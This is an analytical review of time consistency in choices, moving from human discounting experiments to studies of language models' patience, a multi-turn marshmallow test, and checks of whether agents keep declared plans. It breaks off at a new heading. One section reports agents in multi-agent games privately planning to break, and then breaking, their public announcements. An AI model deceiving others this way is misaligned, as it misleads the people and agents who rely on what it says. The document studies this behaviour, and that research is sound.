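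| Properties that hold | Students (of 117) | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | Yes |
| Time consistency only | 15 | Yes |
| Stationarity only | 25 | No |
| Time invariance only | 12 | No |
| None | 24 | No |

A researcher who assumed time invariance and used only the first day's choices would have misjudged 40 of the 117 students. Of these, 15 looked inconsistent but kept to their plans, and 25 looked consistent but broke them. Only three students fitted the textbook account, in which a time-invariant person favours immediate money and so breaks her plans.

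The coin toss may have given students a reason to repeat themselves, since matching answers removed the risk it created. In a second experiment, Halevy did not tell students that they would choose again, and paid them only for the later choice. Of the 59 who took part, 42 per cent were time-consistent, compared with 48 per cent in the first experiment. Students counted as time-consistent only if their switching points matched to the dollar. Allowing a difference of one dollar raises the figures to 56 per cent in the second experiment and almost 60 per cent in the first. But no student answered the same question twice under the same conditions, so some of the remaining mismatch may be noise of the kind that Busemeyer and colleagues measured.

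### What people learn in between

Comparing B with C is the right test of time consistency, but it takes a month, and people may learn something in that time that changes their choice. The student who ran out of cash may have been consistent but unlucky. The snack experiment had the same problem. Strack and Taubinsky proved that, for single-peaked preferences, only a reversal that happens every time rules out consistency. People could therefore be consistent even if most of those who planned to wait for the 110 take the 100 instead.

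The same uncertainty affects estimates of β. In an example from Strack and Taubinsky, workers plan to split a task equally between two days, but when the first day comes, they do only 45 per cent of it on average. Suppose the cost of effort rises with its square, each day's difficulty is drawn independently from the same distribution, and workers learn both difficulties on the first day. Then β is 0.82, which is mild present bias. Other assumptions about how the two difficulties are related and when workers learn them fit the same data perfectly and give values from 0.56 to 1.53. A β above 1 would mean that workers put extra weight on the future. To estimate β reliably, a researcher needs something whose value to the chooser does not change between the two dates, such as money in the distant future.

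*Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark* (Harrison, Lau and Yoo, 2024) illustrates how plans can fail without present bias. The researchers questioned 413 adults in autumn 2009 and 182 of them again between April and October 2010. Participants chose between 1,500 or 3,000 kroner sooner and a larger sum later, at annual interest rates of 5 to 50 per cent. They also chose between lotteries, which let the researchers separate impatience from the declining value of extra money. The analysis corrected for who agreed to take part and who came back.

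In the first round, the average discount rate was 10.9 per cent a year and β was 1.002, which is almost exactly constant discounting. In the second, the rate was 7.5 per cent and β was 0.989. Harrison and colleagues could not reject constant discounting for the population in the first round, but they rejected both time invariance and time consistency. A person with these average rates who values every krone equally might choose in 2009 between 3,000 kroner in 2010 and 3,300 in 2011. She values the larger sum at 3,300/1.109 = 2,976 kroner in 2010, so she plans to take the 3,000. When 2010 comes, she values it at 0.989 × 3,300/1.075 = 3,036, so she waits. She changes her plan because she has become more patient, which is the opposite of what present bias would predict.

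Harrison and colleagues estimated a discount function for each round and compared the choices that the two functions predict, rather than asking the Danish participants to rank the same two payments on the same dates twice. Most of a year passed between the rounds, so new circumstances could explain some of the change.

An experimenter has far more control over a language model than over a person. In a fresh call, the model has not run short of cash or found out whether it can trust the payer, unless the prompt says so. The main obstacle in tests of people is therefore mostly absent, and the remaining problems concern how the model reads the prompt.

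### How patient are language models?

The first studies date from 2024. According to *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), researchers compared models' choices with people's, tested whether the language of the prompt mattered, and estimated discount factors from models bargaining with each other. The models they tested are long out of date. Later studies cover many more models but still mainly measure how patient a model is on a single date.

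*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gives language models the Kirby MCQ-27, a standard questionnaire for people. Each of its 27 questions offers a smaller sum today or a larger one later, and the pattern of answers gives an estimate of k, the discount rate in the hyperbolic formula. The estimate was 0.0025 per day for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and 0.0016 for both a Claude and a Gemini model. The human benchmark is 0.013, so by this measure the models are much more patient than people. A payment of 100 due in 100 days is worth about 43 today at the human rate and 80 at Qwen's.

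The same researchers then used a second method, which gave very different results. They kept the immediate sum and the delay from each question and varied the delayed sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the boundary at which the model changed its answer. For Qwen3-4B they found a boundary in 26 of the 27 questions. The median k was now 0.018 and the mean 0.076, which makes the model less patient than people. When they asked it to reason before answering, they found a boundary in only 10 questions. In one case the model chose $31 today over 20 times as much, $620, in a week, reasoning that money in hand "can be useful for immediate needs or opportunities".

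Sometimes the reasoning did not match the answer. Playing a heroin patient, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today, then chose to wait for $280. It also took $47 today over $924 later but waited for $925, giving almost the same argument for immediate money both times. Sampling noise could cause a single flip like that, but it would not explain why the two methods disagree so widely about the same model. The researchers conclude that these models lack a stable preference function.

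Neither method tests stationarity, time invariance or time consistency. The smaller sum is always immediate and the choice is always made today, so the results cannot show what happens when both payments move or when the choice is made on a different date. The researchers describe the refusals of large delayed sums as present bias, but someone with a very high constant discount rate would also refuse them and would never reverse a plan.

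#### Estimating beta and delta from two answers

Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, come closer to testing stationarity. They put 14 survey questions to seven models, most of them from OpenAI, 100 times each, and compared the median answers with those of people in 53 countries. In two of the questions, respondents gave the sums X in one year and Y in ten years that would be as attractive as $100 now. In the beta-delta formula with t in years, 100 = β × δ × X and 100 = β × δ¹⁰ × Y, so δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δ × X).

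They report that δ was above 1 for four of the models, which would mean that rewards become more valuable the longer they are delayed. This is hard to reconcile with the models' median answers in the same paper, which ranged from 100 to 110 for X and from 150 to 310 for Y. Any pair from those ranges gives a δ between about 0.88 and 0.97. The claim should therefore be given little weight unless the individual answers, which could differ from the medians, support it.

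In the median answers across the seven models, the implied yearly interest rate rises with the delay, whereas hyperbolic discounting and present bias both make it fall. The median is $105 for one year, which implies 5 per cent a year, and $259 for ten years, which implies about 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, $100 would grow to only $163 in ten years. The beta-delta formula gives a β of about 1.05 for these answers. Erdem and Ashok report a higher value, 1.13, for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is what the formula gives for answers of $100 and $310. A model that answers $100 for a one-year delay may be adding no compensation over a short period and applying a familiar rate of return over a long one.

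These choices test only one of the three properties, stationarity, because every answer comes from the same date. The test is indirect, since it assumes that twice as much money is twice as good and that the beta-delta formula is correct, and it includes no choice between two delayed payments. Comparing questions A and B would require neither assumption.

#### Checking that the model can do the task

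Answers like these are hard to interpret without knowing whether the model understands the problem. Fish and colleagues check this in a test they call Patience versus Impatience, which gives each model three scores. The first measures how it trades off money against delay, the second measures whether its choices are coherent, and the third measures competency, meaning how well it does when the conflicting goals are replaced by a single well-defined one. A competency task might ask, for example, which payment leaves the most in the bank at a stated interest rate. If a model often gets that wrong, its apparent impatience may only reflect errors in arithmetic.

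The models tested were released between May 2024 and November 2025, and the great majority of the recent ones scored high on both competency and coherence. This makes it harder to dismiss all results on models' patience as confusion, as one might after seeing Qwen3-4B turn down $620. However, a patience score measures how much a model discounts, and a model could be highly coherent on one date and still break every plan. The test consists of separate one-off questions and does not compare a plan with a later choice, so it does not test time invariance or time consistency. A single patience score cannot establish stationarity either.

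### Separating preference from order and wording

As with the gamble, the layout of a question can affect a model's answers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gave each of 30 models 960 prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum of $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts set no deadline for judging the result, so either choice was reasonable. In these prompts, the order of the options had a very large effect on some models' choices and very little effect on others'.

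| Model | Chose the later sum when it came second | Chose the later sum when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later sum 55 per cent of the time on average, but this mostly reflects a tendency to pick whichever option was listed second, rather than near indifference between the sums. The preferences of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 changed little when the order was reversed. GPT-5.4 also responded to the amounts, choosing $100,000 in ten years 62.5 per cent of the time but always choosing to wait when the later sum was larger than that.

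Other prompts stated a deadline. If only results within two years count, a payment in ten years is worthless, so the six-month payment is the only sensible choice. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always chose the six-month payment when the deadline was one, two or five years away. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose it half the time, because it usually picked whichever option was listed first. With a two-year deadline, its answer always changed when the options were swapped.

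The researchers doubt that the Claude models earned their perfect scores by reasoning about delivery. These models almost never chose the larger payment when the deadline was under ten years and nearly always chose it when the deadline was exactly ten years, which the researchers attribute to a simple cut-off. But the larger payment always arrived in ten years, so a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point. Varying the delivery date would separate the two explanations. Under either one, these prompts test comprehension and none of Halevy's three properties, because the deadline changes which payments count, not when the model chooses.

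In the same study, describing the situation in eight different ways, for example as a personal choice or a committee's decision, moved some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others. Fish and colleagues reran their patience test with 36 versions of the prompt and found little change in the main score. The two findings are compatible because the models and rewordings were different, but they suggest that experimenters should check how wording affects the model they are testing.

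In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Each model read eight choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and gave the number of the first one where it would wait for the larger sum. The researchers converted this number into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. For two reasoning models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, the difference in discount factor between the two instructions was close to the maximum possible, 0.33. The differences for the other models were much smaller, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

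A model that follows an instruction to be patient is doing what the user asked, so a large difference is not evidence that its preferences are unstable. The results are more useful as a warning about the answer format. Grok-3, for example, gave identical answers in every trial. A model that always returns the same number from 1 to 8 will appear to have a precise and perfectly stable discount factor, whatever the sums and dates are. Mazyaki and colleagues asked all their questions from a single date, so they tested none of the three properties.

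### Moving the stated date

None of these studies asks a model question C. That would require offering the same payments on the same calendar dates while moving the stated "today" forward. Halevy did this by waiting four weeks, but with a model, three sets of fresh calls are enough.

| Prompt | Stated date | Options |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March | 100 on 1 March, or 110 on 2 March |
| B | 1 March | 100 on 31 March, or 110 on 1 April |
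| C | 31 March | 100 on 31 March, or 110 on 1 April |

Prompts B and C are identical except for the stated date, so a reliable difference between them is direct evidence of time inconsistency. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model takes the 100 in 80 per cent of calls with prompt A and 30 per cent with prompt B. If it takes the 100 in 80 per cent of calls with prompt C, it is time-invariant and breaks its plan, as the beta-delta formula predicts. If it does so in 30 per cent, it is time-consistent despite the reversal between A and B. Another model might take the 100 in 30 per cent of calls with both A and B but 80 per cent with C, and its inconsistency would show up only with prompt C.

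The comparison needs the noise baseline described for the decision tree, and the options need to appear in each order equally often. It would also help to vary the later sum from 99 to 110, as Halevy did, with a separate call for each amount. This would show how large the later sum must be for the model to choose to wait a day. It would also show whether the model ever chooses to wait for less money, which would suggest that it has misread the question. To check competency, the experimenter can ask the model which payment comes first and how many days away each one is.

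Some differences between the prompts could still change the model's answers without a change in its preferences. The model might take the later date in prompt C as a sign that the payer has proved reliable, so every prompt should state that the money is already set aside and certain to arrive. The last day of March may suggest bills or the end of a financial quarter, so the experimenter should repeat the test with other starting dates. If the system prompt contains the real date, it should not conflict with the date in the test prompt.

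The hardest design decision is whether to write "today" beside a payment or give only its calendar date. People feel the pull of money they can have at once, but a model can identify a payment as immediate only from the text. With calendar dates alone, it has to compare the payment date with the stated current date. If its answers to B and C differ only when "today" appears next to the 100, it may be reacting to the word, perhaps because its training data contains so many questions in which people take the money now. If they also differ with calendar dates alone, the model is treating immediate payments differently even when it has to identify them itself. An experimenter can also move the current date forward several times within one conversation, so that the model repeatedly decides whether to keep waiting.

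## A twenty-step test of waiting

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung adapted the Stanford marshmallow test to make a model decide repeatedly whether to wait. In the original test, psychologists left a young child alone with a treat and promised a second one if the child waited. They tell the model that it has one marshmallow, can eat it at any time, and will get two if it waits 20 minutes. A program then announces each minute and prompts the model for its decision. If the model answers "I eat the marshmallow", it scores 1 and the run ends. If it answers "I wait" every time, it scores 2.

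The researchers collected 84,540 runs from eight models, all of them small or since superseded. They varied four features of the prompt:

- whether the model was alone or could see what other agents had chosen
- its age, which was child, adult, senior or unstated
- its appetite for sweets, which was craving, liking, neutral or unstated
- whether it had to question itself before answering or could choose to, with at most three questions a minute.

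These make 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 64 conditions, and every model went through all of them.

Waiting is better at every step for a chooser who wants as many marshmallows as possible. Backward induction gives this answer, but a model can also reach it by comparing 2 with 1 each time.

### Survival and hazard

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment, suits this test because each run either ends in a claim at some step or lasts all twenty steps. Survival is the share of runs still waiting after a given step. The hazard is the chance that a run still waiting ends in a claim at the next step. Survival is the product of the chances of waiting (one minus the hazard) at each step so far.

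Suppose the hazard is always 2 per cent. After one step 98 per cent of runs are still waiting, after two steps 96 per cent (0.98²), and after twenty steps about 67 per cent (0.98²⁰). About a third of the runs end early even though the model gives the better answer 98 times out of 100. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same constant-hazard model to AI agents working on longer tasks, where each step could end the attempt. With a constant hazard, the runs have a half-life. At 2 per cent a step, half of them would claim within about 34 steps.

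A hazard that changes can lead to the same final figure. The table compares three invented cases.

| Chance of claiming at each step | Still waiting after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2% | 98% | 82% | 67% |
| Rises steadily from 0.19% to 3.8% | 99.8% | 90% | 67% |
| 12% at the first step, then 1.4% | 88% | 78% | 67% |

The first case looks like random slips. In the second, something builds up during the wait, and in the third, most of the risk has passed after the first answer. Counting only the runs that reached the end would not distinguish the three cases. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival analysis to adversarial conversations with nine models, and gives as a main reason that the method separates whether a conversation fails from when it fails.

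### When the models claimed

In all, 14,025 runs ended with a claim, which is 16.6 per cent of the total. (The paper gives 17.6 per cent, apparently because it averages over conditions with different numbers of runs.) At the first step, 6.2 per cent of runs ended with a claim. Survival then fell from 93.8 per cent to the reported 82.4 over the other 19 steps, which implies an average hazard of about 0.7 per cent, or one claim in every 150 answers. A constant hazard of about 1 per cent would give the same final survival, but with far fewer claims at the first step. The pooled data therefore look most like the third row of the table, although nearly two thirds of the claims came after the first step.

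Not all of the models followed this pattern. The next table shows how the researchers described each model's hazard and how many claims they coded a reason for.

| Model | When its hazard was high | Coded claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Low throughout | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Low throughout | 267 |
| Qwen3-235B | Low throughout, or early | 934 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Early | 1,363 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Early | 4,545 |
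| DeepSeek 3.1 | Early, or dependent on the condition | 3,350 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early and again late | 2,123 |
| Devstral Small | Early and again late | 1,183 |

Qwen and DeepSeek have two descriptions because the paper classifies them inconsistently, so the groups are only a rough guide. The paper also does not report how many runs each model had, so the counts cannot be converted to rates. Gemini and DeepSeek supplied 57 per cent of the coded claims and so had a large influence on the pooled curve.

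The rise for Llama and Devstral in minutes 14 to 19 is the most surprising result, because impatience should matter less as the second marshmallow gets closer. In one of the paper's sample runs, GPT-4o-mini, playing an adult with no strong feelings about sweets, waited until minute 17 and then ate the marshmallow.

#### Why a pooled hazard can fall

A falling hazard may mean that models become steadier once they have started to wait, but it can also appear when no run changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tenth of the runs have a 50 per cent chance of claiming at every step and the rest have a 0.5 per cent chance. Across all the runs, the hazard is 5.5 per cent at the first step, 3.1 at the second and 1.9 at the third, and by the tenth it is about 0.5. It falls because the runs with the higher chance of claiming drop out early. After 20 steps 81 per cent are still waiting,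 so this mixture comes close to the real results without any run becoming steadier.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point for curves of agents' success against task length. When the overall hazard falls, the hazard within each task may be falling, constant or rising. Zhao proposes running each task more than once and measuring how often two runs both succeed, because runs of the same task agree more often when tasks differ in difficulty.

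The marshmallow data would allow a similar check, since each combination of model and condition has about 165 runs on average. In the invented mixture, two runs picked at random would both reach the end 66 per cent of the time. If the impatient tenth consisted of entire conditions, such as children who crave sweets, two runs from the same condition would both reach the end 74 per cent of the time. The researchers' regression adjusts for the model and the condition, but it assumes that a persona (the character a prompt tells a model to play) multiplies the odds of claiming by the same factor in every model. The results for Gemini alone make that assumption look doubtful.

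Within a single condition, the hazard may also fall because the model can see its earlier answers. After nine replies of "I wait", a tenth is the natural continuation. To test this, an experimenter could save a transcript at minute 10, sample the next answer a few hundred times, and compare the share of claims with the share in fresh calls that state only that ten minutes have passed.

### The assigned characters

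Most of the variation between conditions came from the personas. The researchers compared the odds of claiming at a step, which are the chance of claiming divided by the chance of waiting. These odds were 8.65 times as high for a child as for an adult, and 5.6 times as high for a senior. They were almost four times as high for a persona craving sweets as for a neutral one. Such differences compound over 20 steps. If an adult had a 0.2 per cent chance of claiming at each step, 96 per cent of adults would reach the end, but a child's chance would be 1.7 per cent and only 71 per cent of children would.

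Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds of claiming by 10 per cent, and seeing the other agents' choices had no detectable effect. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports larger effects in 19,200 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone, where compulsory questions raised the odds by 42 per cent and visible choices by 28 per cent. The odds for a child were 66 times those for an adult. The counts match Gemini's in the larger study so closely that these are probably the same runs and should not count as a replication.

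When the researchers left out both age and appetite, nearly every run reached the end, both in the pooled data and in Gemini's. The claims therefore depend largely on the character the model was told to play. A model that plays a small child with a craving for sweets and eats the marshmallow has arguably done what the prompt asked. Such a character may even value one marshmallow now more than two later, and then the score of 1 or 2 doesn't measure whether the choice was good.

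A persona can produce this result without any waiting. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 a single question, in which a girl called Janice could have one candy now or two in two hours. In GPT-4's answers, Janice took the one candy at age two and waited at age five, while the answers for age three were mixed. The researchers collected only ten answers for each age, but the pattern is roughly what people expect of children, and a model could reproduce it from descriptions of children in its training data.

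### A famous experiment

The marshmallows, the room and the wait of several minutes make the source of the test easy to recognise. Recognition could push a model either way, because in the well-known story many children give in but waiting is admirable. This could explain the results, since a model with no persona might give the "right" answer and wait, while a model playing a child might eat because children in the story do.

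In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested how much recognition matters in other classic experiments. In one of them, Asch's study of conformity, several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant replies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 83 per cent of trials when the prompt named the experiment and in none when it did not. Naming the experiment had no effect on two Llama models. The larger one changed its behaviour when Bose also told it to value group harmony, following the group in 46 per cent of trials with the textbook lines and in 4 per cent with invented symbols in their place.

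The marshmallow prompt does not name its source, and in Bose's conformity test familiar content had no effect on its own. This is some evidence that recognition is not the full explanation. But the Llama result suggests that a persona can have much more influence when the material is familiar, and most of the marshmallow runs combined a persona with familiar material. In Bose's test of returning favours, a model told to be agreeable always complied with a request and one told to be sceptical almost never did, whether or not anyone had done it a favour. Bose calls this persona dominance, meaning that the experiment measures the persona instead of the effect it was designed to find.

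Replacing the marshmallow with something unfamiliar would help separate these explanations. The prompt could offer one unit of credit now or two after the twentieth round, and leave out the room and the minutes. If a model still claimed the credit early when told that it is a child, the persona alone would be enough to produce early claims. If early claims became rare, the familiar story was probably contributing.

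### The reasons given before a claim

The researchers also collected what each model wrote just before it claimed. They read 100 of these passages to define seven categories, then used Gemini 3.0 Flash to classify all 14,025. It assigned a category to 13,780 of them, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 200.

| Reason | All claims | Steps 0–5 | Steps 14–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
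| Impulse or craving | 37.4% | 42.6% | 16.0% |
| Weighing costs and benefits | 34.4% | | 42.4% |
| Rules and self-control | 12.8% | | |
| Fatigue or boredom | 10.6% | | 19.7% |
| What others were doing | 2.5% | | |
| Misunderstanding the rules | 1.6% | | |
| A special opportunity | 0.8% | | |

Empty cells mark figures that the paper's text does not give. The researchers doubt that the shift from craving to fatigue means anything in the model is being used up, though it resembles a person's patience wearing out. They think the model has probably learned how people write about self-control, and they add that the task makes talk of tiredness more plausible after 15 minutes than after one.

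The reasons also match the personas closely. Impulse accounted for 54 per cent of the children's claims, while 64 per cent of the seniors' claims were justified by weighing costs and benefits. Given the stated payoffs, weighing them should favour waiting, so the model must have misjudged the payoffs, given weight to something in the persona, or written the justification to fit an answer it was already going to give. The labels cannot distinguish these possibilities, and they cover only runs that ended in a claim, so nobody knows how often a model wrote about its craving and then waited.

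The paper's abstract emphasises that passages with more elaborate reasoning were more often self-contradictory, meaning that they contained statements both for waiting and for claiming. The effect is very small, with a rank correlation of 0.04. Contradictions appeared in 0.4 per cent of the passages with the fewest reasoning words and 1.9 per cent of those with the most. Part of the effect may come from the measure, which counted words such as "but" and "however" as signs of reasoning. A writer who gives a reason to wait and then claims is likely to use one of them.

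### Is an early claim a broken plan?

Impatience can explain a claim at the first step, but not one made after a period of waiting. Even at the first step it would have to be extreme, since a reward 20 minutes away would have to lose more than half its value. With n minutes left, a chooser whose discount function is D waits if 2 × D(n) is greater than 1. D(n) rises as n falls, so if waiting is worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile at every later step. A chooser with exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting or present bias therefore either claims at the first step or never claims.

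A late claim therefore needs some other cause, such as a random slip, a change in what the model is trying to do, or confusion as the transcript grows. It also looks like a broken plan. Someone who prefers a marshmallow sooner has no reason to wait ten minutes for the same single marshmallow, so her waiting makes sense only if she meant to reach the end. One might infer such a plan from a person's waiting.

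When applied to a model, the inference assumes that the model waited for the sake of the final reward, which is what the test is meant to establish. A program with no plan that answered "I eat the marshmallow" at random, once in every 150 replies, would leave the same kind of record. The experiment did not have the models state a plan before the first minute, as a test on the decision-tree design would. Such a test would also need closer payoffs, because models without a persona almost always waited for the second marshmallow, leaving very few claims to compare with their plans.

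## Declared plans and announced intentions compared with actions

In the marshmallow test, researchers can infer a model's plan only from the fact that it waited. Three studies from 2026 had models state their intentions before acting. The studies measured different things, and their results varied widely. In some games, models acted against nearly every announcement they made. Agents with a written plan kept to it in 12 to 68 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the task. Models playing poker did what they had just said they would do about 99 per cent of the time. Only some of the mismatches between stated intentions and actions could be failures of time consistency.

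### A private plan, a public announcement and an action

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of the same game. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan that included its intended action. The agents then announced their intended actions in turn, and each could read the announcements made before its own. These announcements were free and non-binding. Finally, each agent read all the announcements and chose its real action.

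The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In three of the games, players had two possible actions:

- **Diner's dilemma.** Five people split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, while the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Choosing the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and 6 to the bill, of which she pays a fifth, or 1.20. She gains 3.80 whatever the others order, but everyone gets 3 if all five order cheaply and only 2 if nobody does.
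- **El Farol bar.** Going to the bar pays 10 if at most two of the five players go and −5 if more do. Staying at home pays 0.
- **Volunteer's dilemma.** A volunteer gets 0. The others get 1 each if somebody volunteers and −5 each if nobody does.

In the other three games, players chose a number from 0 to 5, such as how many fish to take from a shared lake. The table covers the groups in which all five agents ran on the same model. Each cell gives the share of announcements that the agents broke, then the share of those breaks where the private plan already differed from the announcement.

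| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% / 100% | 27% / 98% | 98% / 100% |
| El Farol bar | 49% / 32% | 37% / 74% | 99% / 100% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% / 4% | 62% / 44% | 66% / 87% |
| Tragedy of the commons (fishing) | 74% / 54% | 54% / 89% | 10% / 28% |
| Public goods (paying into a pool) | 25% / 92% | 20% / 92% | 88% / 95% |
| Weakest link (joint effort) | 15% / 76% | 0% | 25% / 75% |

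Across all 18 combinations, the agents broke 49 per cent of their announcements, and they had already planned 79 per cent of these breaks in private. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the weakest-link game but broke more than half of its announcements in two other games.

The share of announcements a model breaks can change greatly while its actions stay the same. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round but only 6 per cent in the second. Its average payoff stayed at about 2, so it was ordering the expensive dish almost every time and had stopped announcing the cheap one. More oddly, Llama announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so its five agents earned about 3 each while breaking nearly every announcement.

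### Deception, revision and inconsistency

Someone who plans to announce that she will order the cheap dish and then order the expensive one, and does both, has followed her plan. She has deceived other people, or at least tried to, but she has been time-consistent. To detect a failure of time consistency, researchers must compare her action with her private plan rather than with her announcement.

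An agent may have good reason to break even its private plan, because it reads the other agents' announcements before it acts. The volunteer's dilemma illustrates the three possibilities.

| Private plan | Announcement | What the agent then reads | Action | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't volunteer | "I'll volunteer" | What it expected | Doesn't volunteer | Deception, with the plan kept |
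| Volunteer | "I'll volunteer" | Two unexpected promises to volunteer | Doesn't volunteer | Revision after new information |
| Volunteer | "I'll volunteer" | What it expected | Doesn't volunteer | Time inconsistency |

The revision in the middle row is justified if the promises are believable enough. Let p be the probability that at least one other player volunteers. Not volunteering then has an expected payoff of p − 5(1 − p), which is more than the volunteer's 0 when p is above 5/6. An agent that thought p was one half when it planned to volunteer, and thinks it is nine tenths after reading the promises, should decide not to volunteer. If all five agents reason this way, nobody volunteers and each loses 5, but the revision is still consistent despite the unlucky outcome.

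Shi and colleagues call a break "impulsive" when the announcement matched the plan and the action did not. They also have a category for agents that planned to lie but then did what they announced. With only two possible actions, the action contradicts the private plan in both cases, so adding the two shares gives the rate of broken plans. (With numbers from 0 to 5, an action can differ from both the plan and the announcement, so the sum is not reliable in the other games.)

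| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| El Farol bar | 38.5% | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 46.3% | 35.6% | 9.5% |

Within a single round of the diner's dilemma, the others' announcements cannot change which order is best for a player, and the models almost never changed their plans. In the other two games, the best action depends on what the others do, and GPT and Claude changed their plans in about a third to a half of cases. We would expect this pattern if most of the changes were revisions in response to announcements. Llama is the exception, since it barely responded to announcements in the El Farol game. Its agents planned to stay at home, announced that they would go, and then stayed at home.

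Some of the "deception" may also be honest revision. An agent in the El Farol game might plan to go, read that two others are going, and then announce that it will stay at home and do so. Because the announcement differs from the plan, the scheme classifies the agent as having planned to lie, although it misled nobody. Claude's figure for that category in the El Farol game was 22 per cent, the highest of all.

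The scoring compared only the agent's single intended action with its final one, although the prompt for the private plan also asked how the agent would react to the others' announcements. An agent could therefore plan to volunteer unless two others promised to, leave the job to them when they did, and be scored as having departed from its plan. Reading the conditional parts of the plans would settle many of the doubtful cases. An experimenter could also take a saved conversation, replace the others' announcements with the ones the agent had expected, and sample the final choice again. If the agent still departed from its plan, new information could not justify the change.

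The low rates in the diner's dilemma do not show that the models have stable preferences, because the final prompt repeated each agent's private plan and announcement, and the agent may have copied the plan. The researchers also caution that a private plan is generated text and may not reflect how the model reaches its decision.

### Plans for tasks with many steps

Agents that use software or websites often write a plan and then carry it out over dozens of actions. To find out whether they follow such plans, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had models choose one of four planning modes before starting a task:

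- **Predefined:** write all the steps first and follow them without changes.
- **Sequential:** carry out one step at a time and update the remaining steps after seeing each result.
- **Hierarchical:** split the task into subgoals and pass each one to a separate worker.
- **Search:** write several alternative plans, try each one from the start, and keep the best attempt.

In the basic condition, the model received its own plan as text but was not forced to follow it. It worked in a standard ReAct loop, in which it reasoned, took one action, read the result and repeated. A program then matched each declared step to the model's actions. It counted a plan as kept only if every step it could check appeared in the declared order, though the model could take other actions in between.

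The tasks came from four collections. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems to fix. The agents kept 25 to 68 per cent of their plans with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 24 to 42 per cent with Qwen3.6-35B and 12 to 61 per cent with Gemma-4-26B. The paper's abstract gives 22 to 45 per cent for three of the collections, but its detailed results include Gemma's 12 per cent on SWE-bench. Agents kept hierarchical plans least often, usually fewer than a quarter of them outside WebArena.

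Long plans failed much more often than short ones, as expected when a single missing step counts as failure. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek kept to 39 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 31 per cent with six or seven and 10 per cent with eight to ten. If it had a constant 81 per cent chance of keeping to each step, the figures would be about 39, 26 and 15 per cent. A constant chance per step does not explain the steeper drop on ALFWorld, where Gemma kept to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps but only 5 per cent of those with six or seven.

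Some of the long plans may have been left unfinished because each run was limited to 24 actions. Even the program that follows a predefined plan without changing it completed the whole plan in only 54 to 73 per cent of ALFWorld tasks. If an agent follows its plan in order until it reaches the limit, the unfinished steps are not evidence that it changed its mind.

#### When leaving the plan is sensible

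These agents learn something after almost every action, and the matching program does not account for this. In one published example, an agent has to heat a tomato and writes a plan with two alternatives, one if the tomato is in the fridge and one if it is on the countertop. The agent opens the fridge, then goes to the countertop and takes the tomato from there. If its plan had mentioned only the fridge, going to the countertop would have been the obvious thing to do, but the program would have recorded a missing step.

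The problem is worst for sequential plans, because that mode explicitly allows the agent to update its later steps. An agent that revises such a plan is doing what it said it would do. The study therefore measures how closely agents follow a written list, and does not distinguish broken plans from justified revisions. Separating the two would require finding the first departure from the plan in each run and checking whether anything the agent had just observed gave it a reason for the change. A stricter test would put the agent back at the same step with an observation that the plan had anticipated.

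It is also hard to say when a free-form series of actions matches a plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and disagreed about 29 of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35. The program agreed with each of them almost as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, but agreement was low in all three comparisons.

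#### Whether enforcing the plan helps

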